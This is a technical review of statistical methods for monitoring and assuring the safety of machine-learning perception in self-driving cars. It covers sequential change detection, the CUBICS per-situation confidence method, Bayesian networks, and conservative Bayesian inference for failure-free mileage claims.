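Another remedy is to start a new test at every observation and raise an alarm when any of them does. The monitor then always includes a test that began just before the change. The guarantee is weaker, though, because with endless new tests a false alarm will eventually come. Engineers can control only the average time until it does, known as the average run length. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a classic result that this is at least 1/δ observations. At δ = 5%, that guarantees an average of only 20 observations. To guarantee an average of at least a million, δ has to be one in a million, and detecting the doubling then takes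 about 680 pedestrians, however long the good record before it.

Later work looks for changes directly. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) starts a new confidence sequence at each step and signals a change when no value lies in all of them. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) compares a confidence sequence that runs forward in time with one that runs backward from the latest observation. The second method controls both the average run length and the delay, but it builds a new backward sequence at every step, so a record twice as long usually takes at least four times as much computing. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), such methods were the first proven to control the average run length for many problems in which the form of the distribution is unknown.

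### Separate windows, sliding windows and forgetting

Engineers can also limit how much old data a monitor uses. With non-overlapping windows, each observation counts once, which keeps the false-alarm calculation simple. But a burst of eight misses can go unnoticed if four fall at the end of one window and four at the start of the next.

A sliding window always covers the latest observations, so it catches the burst wherever it falls. It also requires many more checks, because a thousand observations contain 901 sliding windows of 100 but only 10 separate ones. Neighboring sliding windows share 99 of their 100 observations, so the chance of a false alarm is lower than for 901 independent checks but higher than for the 10 separate windows.

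Timans and colleagues measured the effect on a system that flags unfamiliar images, as the share of such images grew in steps. They compared the bettor with a simple tracker that raises an alarm as soon as the average error exceeds the 10% limit, and ran both for about 100 settings of the system. The table gives the average delay, measured in observations, and the share of settings in which more than 10% of runs ended in a false alarm.

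| Sliding window | Simple average: delay | Simple average: settings with too many false alarms | Bettor: delay | Bettor: settings with too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all data) | 408 | 4% | 563 | 0% |
| 200 | 180 | 4% | 355 | 0% |
| 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 | 0% |
| 10 | 37 | 73% | 394 | 0% |

Shortening the window from 200 observations to 50 made the simple average much faster but almost useless, and made the bettor only slightly faster. With a window of ten, the bettor became slower again, probably because ten results are too few to choose the size of the next bet well. The best length also depends on the data. For a model that predicts wear in a ship's gas turbine, a window of 50 cut the bettor's delay from 1,416 observations to 394, because the turbine had been healthy for a long time before it deteriorated.

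Exponential forgetting has no sharp edge at which an observation stops counting. Before each new trial is added, the old counts shrink by a factor γ slightly below 1:

α ← γα + s

β ← γβ + f

Here s is 1 and f is 0 after a success, and s is 0 and f is 1 after a failure. An observation made k trials ago has a weight of γᵏ, and the total weight approaches 1/(1 − γ), which is 50 for γ = 0.98. In the earlier example, where the success rate dropped to 80% after 95 successes and 5 failures in testing, plain counting gave an estimate of 0.875 after 100 further trials. With γ = 0.98 and the failures spread evenly, the estimate is 0.835, closer to the true rate of 0.8.

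The drawback of forgetting is that confidence stops growing. With a total weight of 50, the standard deviation at a success rate of 80% stays near 5.6 percentage points, even after a million trials. The test evidence also fades to 13% of its original weight after 100 trials and to practically nothing after 1,000. Forgetting is therefore better suited to monitoring recent performance than to keeping the record that supports a claim. A company can keep both a monitor and a record, since they need only the same stream of successes and failures.

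### Frames that repeat one another

All the calculations so far assume independent observations, which successive camera frames are not. In a simple autoregressive model, the correlation between two frames falls by the same factor ρ with every frame that separates them. For the average of a long series of n frames, the number of independent frames that would carry the same information is approximately

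n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

When ρ = 0.9, a sample of 1,000 frames is equivalent to 1,000 × 0.1/1.9, or about 53, independent frames. At 30 frames per second, 1,000 frames is about half a minute of video.

Ignoring the correlation between frames can make chance variation look like evidence. Suppose the true miss rate is 5% and a monitor records misses in 7% of 1,000 frames. If the frames were independent, the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points, and the excess of 2 points would be almost three standard errors. With 53 effective frames, the standard error is 3 points, so chance could easily explain the excess.

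The guarantee of Podkopaev and Ramdas requires independent observations, though not a constant distribution. Timans and colleagues drop the independence requirement, but their H₀ is stricter, because it holds only if the risk is within the limit at every step, given everything observed before. Suppose misses come in runs, with a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive observations and an overall rate of 5%. The chance of a miss right after another miss is then 90.5%. With a limit of 10%, H₀ is false from the first miss onward, even though the overall rate is within the limit. An alarm would be correct for this H₀ but misleading as evidence against a claim about the average miss rate.

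A safer approach is to count encounters instead of frames. If each pedestrian counts once, as detected in time or not, most of the correlation disappears. Some remains when several pedestrians cross in the same fog, and a company can reduce it by treating a whole trip as one observation. Both choices leave fewer observations, so alarms come later, but the frame-by-frame count is faster only because it treats correlated frames as independent evidence.

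### Missing and late labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method needs correct labels for at least some of the observations made in operation. The labels can arrive late and in batches without affecting the false-alarm guarantee, but late labels delay the alarm. If people take two weeks to label a fleet's recordings, the monitor cannot react to anything that happened in the last two weeks.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) monitor a deployed model without knowing the correct answers. They train a second model to estimate, from the input alone, how large the first model's error will be. These estimates were poor in their tests, so they use them only to separate likely large errors from likely small ones. They flag cases whose estimated error is above a cutoff, which they choose on labeled data so that at most 20% of flagged cases have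 small errors. In operation, software tracks the share of flagged cases, subtracts the share of wrongly flagged cases found in testing and a margin for chance, and compares the result with the earlier rate of large errors.

Suppose that the second model flags 10% of images in testing, and that a fifth of these, or 2% of all images, are wrongly flagged because the first model handles them well. If it flags 15% in operation, the method subtracts the 2% and gives a lower bound of 13% on the share of images with large errors, before the margin for chance. But the flagged share would also reach 15% if low sun made the second model wrongly flag another 5% of images, and the alarm would then be false. The guarantee therefore holds only if wrong flags don't become more common in operation. Amoukou and colleagues checked this assumption with the true labels and found that it held in only about half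 of their cases. In the others, the increase in wrong flags was often below one percentage point.

They compared their method with a version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test that simply uses the estimated errors as if they were real:

| | Harmful changes detected | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial changes in four datasets: large-error method | 83% | 11% |
| Artificial changes in four datasets: estimated errors used directly | 67% | 41% |
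| US census data from other states and years: large-error method | 48% | 2% |
| US census data from other states and years: estimated errors used directly | 1% | 19% |

The large-error method is clearly better, but on the census data, where the changes are real, it missed half of the harmful ones. The absence of an alarm from this method is therefore weak evidence that a model is still safe. These results also come from a more sensitive variant of the test, which counts only large errors that the second model flags. This count can rise because the second model has become better at detecting errors, even if the first model makes no more of them.

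Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, replace the second model with the first model's own uncertainty. They monitor models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabeled data in operation, and they recalculate the cutoff on 1,000 labeled examples as the model changes. Their assumption is weaker because it allows wrongly flagged cases to become more common as long as overlooked errors make up for them. On photographs with increasing noise, it held throughout, while the 2024 assumption failed for classification errors. Their monitor also raised an alarm when a model collapsed and gave the same answer for every image. However, the new assumption failed throughout a test with severe noise when the model did not adjust itself, and SMIRK's detector, which has fixed weights, does not adjust itself either. Checking the assumption also requires labels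 from operation, which the method is meant to avoid needing.

A small number of labels removes the need for such assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label most of the data and use a few true labels to correct it. In its simplest form, the estimate for each step is

risk = (error rate on unlabeled data, according to the labeling model) + (true error rate on labeled data) − (error rate on labeled data, according to the labeling model)

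Suppose the labeling model's labels give an error rate of 12% on the unlabeled images and 10% on the labeled images, where the true rate is 15%. The corrected estimate adds the 5-point difference to the 12%, giving 17%. This estimate is right on average, however bad the labeling model is. A good labeling model only makes the estimate less variable, which leads to earlier alarms.

Zhang and colleagues monitored an image classifier using one labeled and 15 unlabeled examples per step. The classifier's true risk passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. The label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the experiment. In a second test, on a language model that answered exam questions, the true risk passed the limit at step 280. Zhang and colleagues' method raised an alarm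 at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about step 530. With a stronger labeling model, Zhang and colleagues' method raised the alarm at about step 450.

Adding labels from a model shortened the delay by 12% to 20% in the two main comparisons, a useful but modest improvement. The method requires the labeled examples to be a random sample of what the system encounters. Companies often label the recordings in which something seemed to go wrong, which would bias the correction. The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, much more than a company with dozens of SPIs could accept.

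### From an alarm to confidence in a claim

Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest retraining or re-evaluating the model after an alarm, but do not discuss safety cases. In a safety case, an alarm is evidence that a rate has changed. Turning that evidence into a degree of belief in a claim takes a further rule, partly because δ is easy to misread. It is the chance of an alarm if there has been no harmful change, but can be mistaken for the chance that there has been no harmful change if the alarm sounds.

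By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm indicates a harmful change depends on how common harmful changes are, as well as on the test's error rates. Suppose a test detects 80% of harmful software updates and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. If one update in 100 is harmful, an alarm raises the probability that the update is harmful to only 14%. If one in three is harmful, the same alarm raises it to 89%. The test does not provide the starting probability, so engineers have to supply it.

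An alarm may also be consistent with the claim, because a rate can rise and still be within the claim's limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention that engineers can compare performance with a fixed limit instead of with earlier performance. If they use the claim's limit, an alarm is direct evidence against the claim, much as an SPI violation is under UL 4600, but with a known bound on the chance of error.

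The absence of an alarm does not support the claim in the same way, because a monitor with little data also raises no alarm. To support the claim, engineers have to reverse the bet so that the bettor wins money when the risk is below the limit, as Timans and colleagues describe. If the true miss rate is 5% and the claim allows 7%, even the best choice of bet needs about 900 pedestrians to reach a wealth of 20. The result supports the claim only while conditions stay the same. For failures so rare that a fleet may never record one, this approach would need an impractical amount of data, so other methods are necessary.

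A simple way to combine an alarm with the Beta-binomial update is to start a new count of results, keeping the old evidence at a reduced weight. The new count should begin after the alarm, because the results that triggered it are biased towards misses. An alarm in the 100-pedestrian window requires at least eight misses, so the window that triggered it will have a miss rate of at least 8%, even if the true rate is still 5%.

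## CUBICS: separate confidence for each driving situation

Engineers who track a single overall miss rate can't tell whether the detector has changed or only the conditions it works in. The overall rate can even fall while the detector gets worse in every condition. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 pedestrians a month:

| | Rain | Clear weather | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 50 missed out of 500 (10%) | 10 missed out of 500 (2%) | 6.0% |
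| Second month | 12 missed out of 100 (12%) | 27 missed out of 900 (3%) | 3.9% |

The miss rate went up in both kinds of weather, but the overall rate fell by about a third because the fleet drove much less in rain. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. A monitor that tracks only the overall rate would raise no alarm.

*Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) uses invented numbers to show that the opposite can also happen. Engineers divide the ODD into five operating conditions and expect 10% of miles to fall in the most dangerous one. Five test cars then drive 500 miles without an accident, about a quarter of them in that condition. If the engineers pool all the miles, their confidence that the accident probability is at most 0.003 per mile rises from 82% to 91%. If they update each condition separately, along with the expected mix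 of conditions, their confidence falls to 76%.

The accident-free miles lower the estimated accident rate in each of the five conditions. But the most dangerous condition now carries more weight, so the expected overall rate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles. This is only reasonable if the 500 miles are a sample of future driving. If the engineers chose difficult roads on purpose, they should keep the old mix, and the expected rate falls to 1.95. (These three rates follow from Popov's numbers but are not in the paper.)

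### One record per situation

*CUBICS* presents a method of the same name, which Herd and Kelly developed with Mario Trapp. Engineers choose the conditions that matter, such as rain, wind and time of day, and divide the ODD into situations, one for each combination of the conditions' values. Two values for each of these three conditions give eight situations. Each situation has its own "guarantee", a Subjective Logic opinion on whether the component behaves safely there. Software updates the opinion by counting. The failure rate has to be roughly constant only within each situation, not across the whole ODD.

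The car often doesn't know exactly which situation it is in, for example in light drizzle. CUBICS then splits the observation among the situations in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian, and the probability that it was raining is 70%:

| | Rain | Clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Record before | 80 found, 20 missed | 190 found, 10 missed |
| Estimated detection rate before | 79.4% | 94.6% |
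| Share of the new miss | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Record after | 80 found, 20.7 missed | 190 found, 10.3 missed |
| Estimated detection rate after | 78.9% | 94.4% |

The estimates include the usual imaginary success and failure. For an overall result, the method weights each estimate by how often its situation occurs. If it rains during 20% of encounters, the overall detection rate is 0.2 × 78.9% + 0.8 × 94.4%, or 91.3%. For a city where it rains during half of them, the same records give 86.6%, an adjustment that can't be made with a pooled rate.

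When several conditions are uncertain, CUBICS multiplies their probabilities. A 70% chance of rain and a 60% chance of night give a 42% chance of a rainy night. This is correct only if the conditions are independent, and some are not. Fog, for instance, is more common at dawn than in the afternoon.

### What fractional evidence loses

The 70% probability of rain in the example does not account for the miss itself. The detector misses pedestrians about four times as often in rain as in clear weather, so a miss makes rain more likely. By Bayes' theorem, the miss raises the probability of rain to about 90%, but CUBICS still assigns only 0.7 of the miss to rain.

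Over time, this makes the situations look more alike than they are. Suppose the true miss rates are 20% in rain and 5% in clear weather, and that half of the images are correctly assigned a 70% probability of rain and the other half a 30% probability. The fractional records then settle at miss rates of 13.7% for rain and 11.3% for clear weather. More images reduce the stated uncertainty but do not correct the error. An engineer can calculate the true rates by solving two equations that use the miss rates of the two groups of images, 15.5% and 9.5%.

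Olesen, Lauritzen and Jensen (2013), in *aHUGIN*, discuss a closely related rule, "fractional updating", and warn that it can produce false accuracy, because an observation that reveals nothing about a rate may still increase the number of observations behind it. The exact update is a mixture of distributions that becomes more complicated with every uncertain observation. Their program therefore replaces the mixture after each case with a single distribution that has the correct means and, on average, the correct variance.

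Even this better update can go wrong if nobody observes the situation directly. Olesen and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients and hid from the program which of them had bronchitis. The program correctly learned how often smokers were short of breath, but it overestimated how many smokers had bronchitis and underestimated how often bronchitis made people short of breath. If a car never gets a reliable weather report, the update could misattribute the car's failures in the same way.

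### The synthetic test

The first experiment in *CUBICS* simulates 5,000 operations of a detector in the eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day. Each situation has a fixed failure rate, which is highest on rainy, windy nights. The software starts with almost no information, but by the end all eight estimates are close to the true rates. The distributions are narrower for common situations than for rare ones.

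This confirms that the software counts correctly, but it is weak evidence that the method works on roads, because the simulation meets every assumption of the Beta-binomial update. The simulation also gives the software the true situation each time, so the software never splits an observation and the fractional rule remains untested.

### People in driving images

The second experiment uses BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labeled driving images. Herd, Kelly and Trapp trained YOLOv12, a newer version of the network used for the traffic cones, to detect ten kinds of object. They then tested it on the collection's 10,000 validation images, which they sorted by weather and time of day. Each person in an image counts as one trial. The last column is not from the paper but follows from the counts:

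| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 | 65–66% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 | 64–66% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 | 53–63% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 | 10–44% |

The detector missed 17 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. The pooled rate does not show this, because leaving these 22 people out would change it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

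*CUBICS* uses this situation as an example of a detection rate that looks adequate but needs more tests. The rate looks inadequate, since even the upper end of the interval is only 44%. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, if many of the 22 people stood together in one or two images.

The weighted overall rate is also 65.3%, because the weights come from the same images. Its uncertainty is 0.00174, 21 times the pooled value. The ratio is 15 for bicycles and 25 for cars. Herd, Kelly and Trapp regard the difference as uncertainty that pooling hides.

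Most of it, however, comes from the number of situations, because each has its own prior weight of 2. If engineers divide the data among 15 situations, such as five kinds of weather at three times of day, the average uncertainty is roughly 15 times the pooled value, even if the detector performs equally well in all of them. In ordinary statistics, chance errors in the separate estimates partly cancel out, so the weighted rate would be about as precise as the pooled one as long as the mix of situations stays the same. If engineers expect the mix to change, they should be less certain, by an amount that depends on the size of the change rather than the number of situations.

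### Priors, wrong labels and scarce data

*CUBICS* also tests how sensitive its estimates are to the base rate, the success rate assumed before any evidence. Raising the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the estimate for clear days by only 0.04 percentage points. It moves the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk from 21.7% to 28.3%, but neither change would alter an engineer's decision.

Wrong labels are much more harmful. In this test, software moved up to half of the clear-day evidence into either snowy nights, which had plenty of data, or fog at dawn. The foggy estimate rose visibly even when only a little evidence was wrong. The paper gives these results as curves, but the formulas give the numbers:

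| Share of clear-day evidence mislabeled as foggy dawn | Estimated detection rate in fog | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0.083 |
| 1% | 51% | 0.030 |
| 3% | 59% | 0.013 |
| 10% | 63% | 0.004 |

If 1% of labels are wrong, the apparent detection rate for fog at dawn doubles, because clear days have almost 200 times as much evidence. If 3% are wrong, fog at dawn looks safer than a rainy night. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that realistic errors leave the ranking of situations unchanged. The paper also reports that uncertainty rises as wrongly labeled evidence comes in, but under its formula, added evidence can only reduce uncertainty, so the estimate becomes more confident as well as wrong.

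The scarce-data test has one case, a truck on a foggy night that the detector missed. The raw detection rate is 0%, and the CUBICS estimate is 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. The high uncertainty is appropriate, but the 33% comes almost entirely from the base rate of 0.5.

That base rate is too high when the failure in question is rare. The method assumes a failure probability of 50% in a situation with no data. If that situation makes up 0.1% of driving, the assumption alone adds 500 failures per million to the overall result. A safety case with a target of one in a million could not meet it with this default, so engineers would need a prior based on other evidence.

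### Too many situations, or too few

Every added condition multiplies the number of situations. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 situations, and twenty make more than a million. With a uniform prior, reaching 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 93% takes 41 detections without a miss. If a situation accounts for one encounter in 10,000, the fleet would need about 410,000 encounters to collect those detections, and a single miss would increase that number.

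Using fewer situations leaves more variation within each one. For example, *CUBICS* mentions pedestrians in dark clothing at night. If 80% of pedestrians wear light clothing and the detector finds 95% of them but only 70% of those in dark clothing, the recorded detection rate for that situation is a reassuring 90%. The count also gives a distant, half-hidden person the same weight as someone directly in front of the car. Like any plain count, it gives old results the same weight as new ones.

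Letting similar situations share evidence is a compromise between pooling all the evidence and keeping completely separate records. Popov points out that pooling counts every mile as if the car had driven it in all conditions at once. With separate records, a fault discovered in rain has no effect on confidence in snow, even if the same code runs in both. Popov suggests modeling the dependence between conditions, and Herd, Kelly and Trapp suggest a hierarchy of situations, but neither paper tests its suggestion.

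### Bayesian networks for valet parking

Engineers can also avoid keeping a separate record for each combination of conditions by specifying how the conditions influence one another. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do this for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025). They start from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an object, and draw a fault tree of the events that could lead to it. Each event becomes a node in a Bayesian network, and a table gives its probability for every combination of the nodes that directly affect it.

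This needs far fewer numbers. If a network combines ten yes-or-no conditions two at a time, it has nine tables with four rows each, or 36 rows instead of 1,024. However, the network has to group the right conditions together. If fog is especially dangerous when the sun is low, but the network merges each with other conditions before combining the two, the tables may be unable to represent that extra danger.

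Experts fill in the initial tables, and engineers can later refine them with data from simulation or operation. While the car drives, software enters the current weather, road type and speed, and the network calculates confidence in three parts of the safety case: the training data, the robustness of the model and the adequacy of the tests. Confidence can drop as soon as rain begins, before any failure occurs. But entering "rain" only selects different rows of the tables. A missed pedestrian does not change the network's estimates unless someone revises the tables, whereas CUBICS updates its estimate after every observation.

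Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the network in the CARLA simulator with changing weather. They do not report whether low confidence coincided with missed obstacles. They also used simulated drives to refine the boundaries of the ODD, but the resulting rules need checking because two of them conflict. With the same lighting, visibility and sun angle, one rule puts all speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if rainfall is at most 1.84 cm per hour.

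### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

An earlier approach makes confidence depend on whether the safety case's assumptions currently hold. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Before the mission, engineers use formal verification to prove that the vehicle will neither lose the pipeline nor hit an obstacle. The proof depends on assumptions, for example that the vehicle responds to commands as modeled and that its distance estimates are accurate to within a set error.

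Which assumptions matter depends on the situation. If the vehicle has detected an obstacle, its estimate of the distance must be accurate. That accuracy is irrelevant if it has detected none, but it must not have missed an obstacle. A separate monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and software combines the estimates for the assumptions that currently matter. If all of these assumptions hold, the proof guarantees safety, so the probability that they all hold is a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe.

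The combined probability depends on how the assumptions are related. If two assumptions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and are independent, both hold with probability 0.72. Without independence, the probability could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8. With ten assumptions at 0.9 each, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, tested the idea on the underwater vehicle and on a simulated car that has to climb a hill within a time limit. Each system had two monitored assumptions. When at least one of them was violated, the car still succeeded 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe 6% of the time, so violations were a strong warning in both cases. Multiplying the two confidences gave these results:

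| | Car on a hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 2,002 | 194 |
| Chance of ranking a safe case above an unsafe one: better single monitor | 70% | 80% |
| Chance of ranking a safe case above an unsafe one: both combined | 78% | 82% |
| Average gap between combined confidence and actual safety rate | 13 points | 11 points |
| Largest overestimate of safety in any confidence range | 18 points | 18 points |

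The combined confidence predicted safety better than either monitor alone, though only slightly for the underwater vehicle. The lower bound is valid for the true probabilities, but the monitors only estimate them, so an overestimate can push the bound above the actual safety rate, as the last row shows. Adjusting the monitors to be more conservative removed the overestimate for the underwater vehicle but barely changed it for the car, where the errors were in the most confident predictions. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning rather than as the final judgment on whether the system is safe.

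## Failure-free driving: conservative Bayesian inference and staged rollout

Over a short window, a safe car and a dangerous one will usually both have no fatal accidents. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving car that matched this rate would complete a million miles without a fatality 99% of the time, and one with ten times the rate would still do so 90% of the time, so that record barely helps distinguish the two.

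### The 3/n rule

If each of n independent trials has the same probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, which equals 5% when pn is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

A thousand clean trials put the failure probability below about 0.3%. Ten clean trials put it only below 26%, slightly lower than the approximation's 30%. Supporting a limit of p takes about 3/p clean trials. Aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours, so demonstrating this statistically would take 3 billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. According to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Western aviation regulators do not ask for a statistical demonstration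 for design faults, but check that developers followed good practice.

The best-known calculation for driving comes from RAND, an American research organization. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers did in 2013. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, equates this to 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour for 12.5 years.

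Waymo reported 271 million autonomous miles in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That is almost the distance in RAND's 2016 estimate, but the total alone does not establish RAND's claim, because the calculation assumes that none of the miles involved a fatality and that the fatality rate stayed constant.

RAND's 95% is also not a degree of belief, which would require a prior. When the data contain no failures, the required mileage depends heavily on the prior engineers choose. Two standard Beta priors, both meant to express ignorance, give about 275 million and 176 million miles for the same claim.

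### Taking the least favorable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), engineers state only the beliefs they can justify. Infinitely many prior distributions fit those beliefs, so engineers use a theorem to find the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim given the observed record. Researchers first developed the method for conventional systems such as nuclear protection software.

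In the simplest case, engineers start with only one belief, held with confidence θ, that the unknown failure probability x is at most ε, their design goal. They want to support the weaker claim that x is at most p, where p > ε. After n failure-free trials, Bayes' theorem multiplies the weight of each possible x by (1 − x)ⁿ. Confidence in the claim is the share of the remaining weight at or below p.

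To find the lowest possible confidence, engineers place the weight where it hurts the claim most:

- The weight θ has to lie between 0 and ε, where it supports the claim. It shrinks most if it all lies at ε, which leaves θ(1 − ε)ⁿ.
- The weight 1 − θ can lie anywhere above ε. Any part of it between ε and p would support the claim, so the least favorable prior puts nothing there.
- Above p, this weight counts against the claim. It shrinks least if it lies just above p, which leaves (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ.

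The confidence in the claim is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a more general theorem that reduces to this formula when there are no failures.

With θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.001, the weight for the claim after 1,000 clean trials is 0.9 × 0.905 = 0.814, and the weight against it is 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037. The confidence is 0.814/0.851 = 0.957. After 3,000 clean trials, the weights are 0.667 and 0.005, and the confidence is 0.993. The next table adds weaker priors and other numbers of trials.

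| Clean trials | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.502 | 0.901 |
| 1,000 | 0.215 | 0.711 | 0.957 |
| 3,000 | 0.623 | 0.937 | 0.993 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A clean window of ten trials adds less than a quarter of a percentage point to confidence in every column. With θ = 0.9, confidence reaches 95% after 830 clean trials, whereas the classical calculation requires 2,995. With θ = 0.1, it takes about 5,700. Being conservative about the shape of the prior can require fewer or more clean trials than the classical calculation, depending on how confident the engineers already are.

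No amount of failure-free operation can support a claim stricter than ε. If p were 0.00005, all of the probability θ could lie between p and ε, where the claim is false, and the guaranteed confidence would be zero even after a billion trials. Bishop and colleagues call the resulting predictions neither useful nor credible once the record is long enough. The remedy is to justify further beliefs, such as a smaller ε held with less confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) allows any number of such beliefs and shows that the result approaches an ordinary Bayesian one as they become more detailed.

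### A worst case for one question only

The least favorable prior depends on the question. For the expected failure probability, it puts the weight 1 − θ at a different point. After 3,000 clean trials in the example above, that point is about 0.00045, which is below p. An engineer who reused this prior for the claim about p would compute a confidence of 100% instead of 99.3%, because the prior puts no weight against the claim. Zhao and colleagues warn that such mix-ups always give optimistic results. A prior that looks pessimistic therefore isn't enough to make a calculation conservative.

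CBI is conservative only about the prior. Like the Beta-binomial update, it assumes independent trials and a constant failure probability. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence could change the results considerably in earlier work with a model that allows correlated failures. The trials must also resemble future use. Summer tests alone don't represent winter driving, and a single test car cannot sample every region where a fleet will operate.

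### Self-driving cars that are probably much safer than people

Zhao and colleagues applied CBI to RAND's questions. They treat each mile as an independent trial with a constant probability of a fatality. The claim is that this probability is no higher than the average for human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the engineering goal ε is 100 times stricter. They also assume that no car can do better than one fatality per 10¹⁵ miles, because a tire or engine can fail on a highway even if the software is perfect.

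With 90% prior confidence that the cars meet the engineering goal, 95% confidence in the claim requires 69 million fatality-free miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. With 10% prior confidence, it requires 476 million.

The saving of about 200 million miles comes entirely from the prior. A company that is 90% sure its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers is already at least 90% sure that they are as safe as human drivers. The 69 million miles raise that figure by five percentage points. The argument therefore depends on whether the company can justify being 90% sure before the cars have driven on public roads.

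Zhao and colleagues suggest a safety subsystem that does not use machine learning and performs a simple action, such as stopping the car. Engineers could verify it by conventional methods. Confidence that it has no dangerous faults would then come from the fraction of past systems verified this way that had none, and simulated driving could add to that confidence. Bishop and colleagues are more skeptical about cars on open roads. Dangerous situations there can be subtle and hard to resolve, and a safety monitor's effectiveness depends on the errors of the particular car it monitors, so a good record in one model does not transfer to another.

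Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety decisions on the trend in disengagements, in which a human driver takes over, even though these happen more often than fatalities. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes overlook real danger, and they may pay less attention as the car improves. A falling rate can also conceal an update that makes the car much worse, because a forecast from the trend will not reflect the change until the new version fails.

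### After a fatality

Inference is harder when the record includes failures. If k failures occur in n trials, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior weight at each failure probability x by xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ instead of (1 − x)ⁿ, and the least favorable prior can change completely. A very low failure probability now fits the data badly because it makes the observed failures nearly impossible. The weight θ therefore shrinks most when it is placed at the lowest possible value, one fatality per 10¹⁵ miles, rather than at ε.

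A single fatality therefore greatly increases the mileage required. Suppose the company has driven its 69 million miles without a fatality and then a car kills someone. If the company blames bad luck and keeps its prior, it needs a total of about 1.56 billion miles, with no further fatality, to regain 95% confidence in the same claim. Zhao and colleagues plot the additional mileage against the length of the earlier record. For extremely long records, the additional mileage levels off at 1/ε, which is 9.2 billion miles here.

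They also compare CBI with other methods for two claims:

| Miles needed for 95% confidence | At most 8.72 fatalities per billion miles, after 43 fatalities | At most 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, after 1 fatality |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test | 4.97 billion | 0.24 billion |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 6.40 billion | 1.15 billion |
| CBI, 90% prior confidence | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

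The classical figures match RAND's formula for showing that the rate is below the human average of 10.9 per billion miles when the true rate is the one in the column heading. This is an easier claim to support than those in the table, for which a classical upper bound would require practically the same mileage as the uniform prior.

Zhao and colleagues defend the gap between the last two rows as being in the interest of public safety. But much of the gap depends on the assumed best possible rate, which doesn't affect the result as long as there are no failures. Raising that rate from one per 10¹⁵ miles to one per 10¹² miles would reduce the 3.88 billion miles to about 2.2 billion, though nobody could test either rate. Engineers who expect failures therefore have to justify their assumptions about both how good the system probably is and how good it could possibly be.

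### Confidence for the next few years

Bishop and colleagues ask how likely the fleet is to have no mishap over a limited future period, such as the next year, rather than whether a car's accident rate is below one in 100 million. A regulator deciding about next year's operation needs this answer more than a lifetime guarantee.

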